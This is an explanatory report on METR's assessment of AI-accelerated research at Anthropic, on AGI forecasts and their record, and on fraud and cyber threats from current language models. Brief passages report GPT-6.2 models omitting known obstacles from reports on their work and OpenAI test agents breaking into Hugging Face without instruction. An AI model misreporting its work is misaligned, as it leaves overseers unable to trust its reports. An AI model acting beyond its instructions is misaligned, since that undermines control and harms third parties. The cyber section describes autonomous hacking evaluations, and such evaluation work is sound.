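Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, headcounts and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, according to Zvi. It didn't try the unreleased models or ask to, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

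The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd was unsure how the two indexes differ, but his best guess was that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's index gives more weight to difficult mathematics. METR plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models over time. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most of the company's employees could start using them.

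Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. It allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the way the index converts results into points. Whether a ten-point gain at the top of the index is as large as one lower down depends on assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. Brinsa reports that under other assumptions METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

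METR's conclusion draws on evidence besides the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3, and some members disagreed. The result was higher than many had expected. Zvi points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

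### What made the line steeper?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, even though larger training runs have always driven much of AI progress. If larger runs used to account for half of Anthropic's progress and have kept growing at the same rate, progress from everything else must now be three times as fast for the total to double.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. On that estimate, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez's account of the findings is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

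There is good reason to doubt that last step. OpenAI's models went through a similar change in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores on Epoch's public index began to rise about twice as fast and kept rising at roughly that rate. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. In November 2026, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist pointed this out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, and asked why Anthropic's change shouldn't be the same improvement arriving a year later. On this view, each company has doubled its pace once, but the industry as a whole has not had the second doubling one might expect if AI's help had added to the gain from reasoning models.

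This is the best alternative explanation so far. A single breakthrough in method can evidently speed up progress for a long time, as OpenAI's did. The explanation also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and OpenAI's internal index, which has risen only about 17% faster since August 2025 than Epoch's estimate of the general trend. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth before late 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. But METR, unlike nostalgebraist, saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

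Anthropic may instead have made one large jump in early 2026, when it introduced Mythos, a larger class of model than its Opus line. The public models alone fit this explanation reasonably well, but the unreleased ones don't, because they keep improving quickly after the jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump combined with a faster trend also matches the data. In that fit, the slope after Mythos is 1.63 times the slope before it, which is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than in METR's main estimate.

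### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public version lacks the analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose which of them relied on material it had to leave out.

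Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other companies a roadmap and increase the risks METR worries about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

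His argument is reasonable, and it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can argue about the slope of the line, as dprkay and nostalgebraist have done, but they can't check what caused it. Zvi thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but the redactions would hide any weak points just as well. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same files. The 80% is the opinion of well-informed people who can't show others how they reached it.

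METR saw no sign that limits on computing power, data or algorithmic progress would hold Anthropic back significantly over the following twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. Its overall estimate may also be too low, since METR mentions evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

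Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development.

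In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. It also said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it described exceeding two as "plausible", though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

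METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already met it.

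Part of the disagreement is about which baseline Anthropic should use. Benzinga describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast Anthropic would work without AI, whereas the threshold in Cotra's summary refers to an earlier period. If METR's best guesses are right, Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace but only 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, so it could meet the threshold on one comparison but not the other. The wording supports Cotra's reading, since "expect" and "plausibly" set a low bar. An early warning should have a low bar, because it would be of little use if it came only after everyone was certain.

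### OpenAI's rating and two rejected results

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, reported that none of them reached the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, the first model at that level that the company has released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with Astra, did not reach the level, as Zvi notes in his review of the card.

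In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, a High rating meant that a model helped each researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. A model could do that while people still chose every research direction. OpenAI makes the assessment itself. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work, which is a problem when nobody has time to repeat their experiments.

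Anthropic says the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these percentages, and the tasks that AI takes over last may be much harder than the first quarter.

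Few tests cover whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. The test covered only two papers, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the result matches accounts from people inside the companies, who say AI does the implementation well and the science less well.

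### How much of this belongs in a forecast?

The rise in benchmark scores is the only measurement that bears directly on the pace of progress. The benchmarks cover tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic supplied the scores for its own unreleased models. The companies' figures for code, productivity and AI-led research are self-reported. They all show increases, but converting them into a rate of progress requires assumptions like Kwa's. The estimates of AI's share of the acceleration and the claim that there are no bottlenecks are expert guesses.

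A forecaster can reasonably assume that Anthropic is now moving perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it did before late 2025. Applying that factor to the fast trend as well would count some of the speedup twice, because the trend already includes some of the same models. Forecasts that put superintelligence within a year depend on a much stronger effect, in which each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

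The next year of scores should help settle whether that is happening. If Anthropic merely got the gain from reasoning models later than OpenAI did, its scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI's help is compounding, the rate should increase again, and this time at other companies too.

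## When do forecasters expect AGI-level AI, and how good is their record?

Published forecasts of when AGI-level AI will arrive range from 2027 to the end of the century. Forecasters disagree less than that range suggests, because they define AGI differently, attach different conditions to their forecasts, and in some cases made them before the events of the past year.

### Where the dates come from

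The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a computer model of AI research. Its researchers choose a range of values for each uncertain quantity, run the model many times, and adjust the results for what they think the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues published the newest forecasts on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic.

The LEAP panel's forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute asks the public and superforecasters the same questions, and reports each group's median answer. Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events.

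AI Impacts, a research group, surveys many more AI researchers. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that, for the latest round, the group invited people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 replies. The results were published in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, when the best model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

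Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports nearly 2,000 responses to the site's AGI question, which sets four conditions. One is a robotics test that requires assembling a model car.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of Google DeepMind's founders, give their dates in interviews and publish no method. Hassabis told WSJ Magazine in October that human-level AI could arrive by 2028 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). In December 2025, Legg estimated a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*).

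The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors | 10 Nov 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures authors | 10 Nov 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
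| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | none stated |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | the same | median 2047 | the same |
| Metaculus users | Feb 2026 | four tests, one of them physical | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | none |
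| Pilot study in the Safety Report | published Feb 2026 | six years' progress in two | 20% (AI forecasting experts), 8% (superforecasters) | none |
| Legg | Dec 2025 | "minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks most people do | 50% by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later | none stated |
| AI Impacts respondents | Dec 2024 | machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2042 | science continues without major disruption |

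The investor Nathan Benaich's prominent forecast is missing because nobody could score it. He ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition, as the Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Benaich is otherwise unusually open about his record. He graded his previous ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

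### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

In August the project was still forecasting an easier milestone, the automated coder. This milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to estimate its arrival date from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

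Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the most bullish of the three, estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed by August. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The method assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially, so that figure has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, putting the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

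The inputs to this method are uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current uplift is 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, and starting from that value moves the date to spring 2030. Using a doubling time of 3.5 months, which he derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves it to November 2027. After weighing this method against two others, Kokotajlo put his median at November 2027, Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take until at least October 2070.

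Lifland and colleagues then changed their minds because of METR's report. They used its best guesses to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, that figure would be roughly 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end.

The authors then estimated the arrival of a SAR in six ways.

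| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help to researchers per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
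| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs in which AI's contribution is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods ignore any further speedup from automation, which would make their dates too late. Others rely on staff's estimates of their own productivity, which would make the dates too early if the staff are exaggerating. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can sustain the loop without more chips. The six dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence, and most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. If the company's recent progress is unusual, most of the dates will be wrong.

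The last method deserves the most suspicion. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The February 2027 date comes from discarding all the runs that disagreed with that figure. This is sound if the model and METR are both right, but such an unlikely result under the model is also a reason to doubt one or the other. To reach even odds, someone who started at 4% would need evidence 24 times as likely if the true figure were 1.7 or above as if it were lower. METR's estimate is hardly that strong, given its wide range and redacted reasoning.

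However, 4% may have been far too low to begin with. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 already included an estimated speedup of at least 1.5. The forecasters accept that their model was wrong, though they could not establish why. They published quickly and warn of possible errors, but doubt these would change the main conclusions. They also found that the predicted date moves later if AI's contribution was already 1.2 in May, because growth since then has been less steep than in most of the runs they had kept.

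Zvi thinks the project has moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of one report. A report that found less acceleration at another company could presumably move it back.

### How much of the spread is real disagreement?

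AI Impacts' survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the same odds that every occupation could be automated until 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart. Given that gap, a difference of five or ten years between surveys may not mean much.

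Some people also set a much lower bar for AGI than others. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers. In it, 22% said AGI already exists, under a definition that required a system to match a well-trained person across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Ajeya Cotra observes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately mean a milder version.

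Hassabis is harder to classify. At Davos in January 2026, he said AGI would have to match Einstein and Mozart, and control a body as an athlete does (Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He thought that was five to ten years away. By late spring he was saying 2030, give or take a year, and in October he said two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which developers train a system only on knowledge from before 1912 and see whether it can derive general relativity. That test is still demanding, but it doesn't require physical skill, so his forecast may have changed partly because his definition of AGI did. Tom's Guide reports that he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AGI seriously.

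Some forecasts also depend on conditions. LEAP's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't strictly multiply. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody slows down. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a SAR in 2027 under that assumption, and a 25% chance to a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 45%. Such a slowdown is a real possibility, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for one, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

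The forecasts still differ widely after these adjustments. TED-AI and LEAP's version of AGI require broadly similar abilities, but the AI Futures forecasters give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale at a reasonable price and that most of the panel recognise it as AGI. Those requirements might add a few years but can't explain the whole difference.

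The median LEAP expert also gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. During the survey, METR measured the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time as 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 1.4 more doublings, which is less than ten months even on the slow trend. The experts evidently expected progress to slow down, whereas the AI Futures Project expects it to speed up.

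Superforecasters are not consistently more sceptical than experts. They gave AGI a slightly earlier date than the experts did, but in the pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* they thought a large acceleration less likely. The report adds that estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That is still low, given that such systems would be close to automating AI research.

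Forecasts also vary with how close people are to the technology. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Staff may expect more because they can see unreleased models, but people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

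### Can language models get there at all?

Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of 475 researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The usual reasons are that hardware is becoming more efficient only slowly and that good training data is running short. (The headline refers to a forecast that Kokotajlo made in January 2026 and has since abandoned.)

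The data shortage matters less than it did, because reinforcement learning can train models on problems with checkable answers instead of more human writing. The question was also only about scaling, so a researcher could have answered "unlikely" and still expected language models to reach AGI with a few new ideas.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, argued in 2024 that the industry's concentration on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. If he is right, companies might already have found a better approach had they spread their efforts more widely, but language models could still succeed.

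A more specific argument is that language models don't improve over months on the job as a new employee does, because their parameters stay fixed once training ends. Hassabis lists learning from experience among the main unsolved problems, along with memory and consistent reasoning. It matters especially for projects that last months, where a model now has to rely on notes it has written for itself. Good enough notes may be sufficient. If they aren't, AGI-level ability will require a new way of learning, and nobody can predict from benchmark scores when that will be invented. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, agrees with the stricter of Hassabis's two positions and expects no AGI this decade.

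Some people who think AI still lacks something it needs for AGI expect it soon anyway. Hassabis lists the gaps but expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In the October survey that Playtech describes, 52% of researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said it already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers.

Language models also appear to be improving across a wide range of ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, language models will complete most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.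 But these figures count work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, which is some way below expert quality, and the tasks are short.

### Forecasts that came too late

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH. They expected the best MATH score to rise from 7% to about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025.

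Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. When he joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

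AI has also nearly reached the time horizon that LEAP's experts forecast for the end of 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older, slower trend. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Progress that doubles a model's score from 2% to 4% would also take it from 10% to about 20%, but he had expected something closer to 12%.

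The largest apparent miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow. If the solution is correct, the median was about 28 years too late. But Todd notes that nobody has formally validated it and that validation could take several years. The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is also unconfirmed, so neither claim should count against the forecasters yet.

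Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several were his own, but the errors are too large and too consistent for his selection to explain them. The errors also extend beyond benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them ten years later.

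Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). He has since moved the date to 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

Amodei's record is mixed. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes him as saying in 2023 that within two or three years AI might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. That was a good forecast. In January 2025 he predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. With 2026 nearly over, METR still finds AI's designs for new evaluations useless.

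*AI 2027* has been graded the most thoroughly, mostly by its own authors. In February 2026 they judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they moved their likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By August they put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. If that pace had held since the scenario was published in April 2025, events set at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029, which is a small error for such an extreme scenario. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other authors expected.

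The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025 it released a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. A major reason was that it now expected AI to speed up research less before AI could do all the coding. METR called that assumption into question in its report eleven months later. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project reported in spring, and then to November 2027.

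These reversals are less worrying than a series of revisions in the same direction. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now, so an unbiased forecaster should sometimes revise in each direction. But AI Impacts' respondents moved their 50% date for machines that can do every task earlier each time, from 2061 to 2059, then to 2047 and 2042. Hassabis also says he is "updating nearer and nearer".

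### Being wrong about benchmarks and being wrong about AGI

AGI-level ability depends on the last of the necessary skills to arrive, while benchmarks mostly test the ones that arrive first. So AI passing benchmarks earlier than forecast doesn't show that LEAP's 2050 is also far too late. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 expected AI to master competition mathematics in 2032 and to run a year-long project unsupervised in 2045. If AI masters the mathematics in 2026, that forecast was six years too late. But the forecaster chose 2045 because of other obstacles, such as learning on the job, and those may be as hard as ever.

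Good test scores have misled people before. Language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

The forecasts that proved right support the same conclusion. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI revenue exceeded the forecasts, and that is harder to dismiss than a high test score because customers were spending their own money. But customers will also pay for AI that makes their staff more productive, so high revenue doesn't show that AI can replace the staff.

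The LEAP experts expected the trend in time horizons to slow, and so far it hasn't. If their AGI date also relied on that expectation, it should be earlier, though nobody can say by how much.

Company leaders have erred in the other direction, though Todd finds that they were only slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. That range includes the Metaculus median of 2033 but ends 15 years before LEAP's median. This range is a rough guide at best, because a correction based on six-month promises may not work for a forecast several years ahead.

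## Which threats need only LLM-level AI?

If today's models are enough to cause a harm, that harm does not depend on whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050. This is mostly true of fraud, cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion and surveillance. All of these threats are older than language models, and people still choose the target and take the decisive steps. The model replaces some of the skill or staff they used to need.

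The evidence varies widely in quality. Police statistics cover fraud and large experiments cover persuasion, but the best evidence on biological weapons is one randomised trial with models now more than a year old. People also disagree about who benefits. *The Dangers of LLMs* argues that language models mostly strengthen those who are already powerful, while investigators who track misuse often describe lone criminals who can suddenly do what only governments could do before.

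### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. AI featured in about 2% of the more than one million internet crime complaints and 4% of the total losses.

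Losses averaged about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, roughly twice the average for internet crime as a whole. This doesn't mean AI makes a scam twice as lucrative, because $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, which costs Americans more than any other online crime (iTnews, *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*).

Voice cloning is a small part of the total. CBS News' *AI scams in Georgia and South Florida* reports just over $5 million for AI-assisted distress scams, which include fake calls from a grandson. *The Dangers of LLMs* gives estimates of more than a billion dollars, which are hard to reconcile with that figure unless they cover many more countries or kinds of scam.

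The FBI thinks its figures are probably too low, because many victims never report a scam, and those who do may not know that a language model wrote the emails. But some of these victims would have fallen for the same scam without AI, and nobody knows how many. Losses from all cyber-enabled fraud rose from $16 billion in 2024 to $17.7 billion in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That increase is serious, but smaller than we would expect if AI had already transformed fraud.

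The consulting firm Deloitte projects that AI will help push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, as a finance professor notes in Samoa News' *AI is supercharging money scams*. If the FBI's figures are a fair comparison, losses would have to grow by half in both 2026 and 2027 to reach that, after growing by about a tenth in 2025.

AI makes old scams cheaper and more convincing. The same professor writes that a few seconds of audio are now enough to clone a voice, and that listeners in one study recognised an AI-generated voice only about 60% of the time. In 2024, fraudsters invited an employee of the design firm Arup to a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer and several fake colleagues, and the employee wired the fraudsters about $25 million.

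Some defences against scams work even if nobody recognises the fake. Scammers still have to receive the money and move it before anyone stops them, so defenders can concentrate on that stage. In 2024 the FBI started warning people who were in the middle of losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud. It has reached more than 8,000 of them and estimates that it saved them over $500 million, or about $60,000 each. Families can also agree on a code word for emergencies, as Georgia's consumer protection office recommends.

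Small gangs gain most from using LLMs for fraud, because they used to lack people who could talk fluently and patiently to strangers. States use LLMs for fraud too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean fraudulent employment scheme that used Claude.

### Cyberattack

The UK government's AI Security Institute has published some of the best tests of AI hacking. It built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

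In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before.

Both simulations are easier than a real attack because the model starts inside the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone has given it access. The institute can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

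The speed of improvement is clearer. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The tests have almost reached their limit, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

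Attackers have also used models against real targets. In autumn 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which an AI agent did 80% to 90% of the intrusion work, according to Samoa News. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, so the AI was saving labour for a strong attacker. People still did the remaining 10% to 20%, which can include the most important decisions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

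On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Under the framework's April 2025 edition, a model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Either ability would go well beyond anything the AI Security Institute's undefended simulations can show.

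However, OpenAI rated its own model, and in August it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI keeps Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests, so most attackers lack a model this strong that will do what they ask. They also need a way into the network and some use for what they find there.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it launched Project Glasswing, which cost more than $100 million and gave defenders of important software early access to the model. *The Dangers of LLMs* credits the project with thousands of fixes and treats cybersecurity as the one area where language models have clearly helped defenders.

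That advantage depends on timing. Defenders who search first can fix a flaw before attackers have a model good enough to find it. When both sides have similar models, the attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed. A fix also protects only the organisations that install it, and a small hospital may take months to do so.

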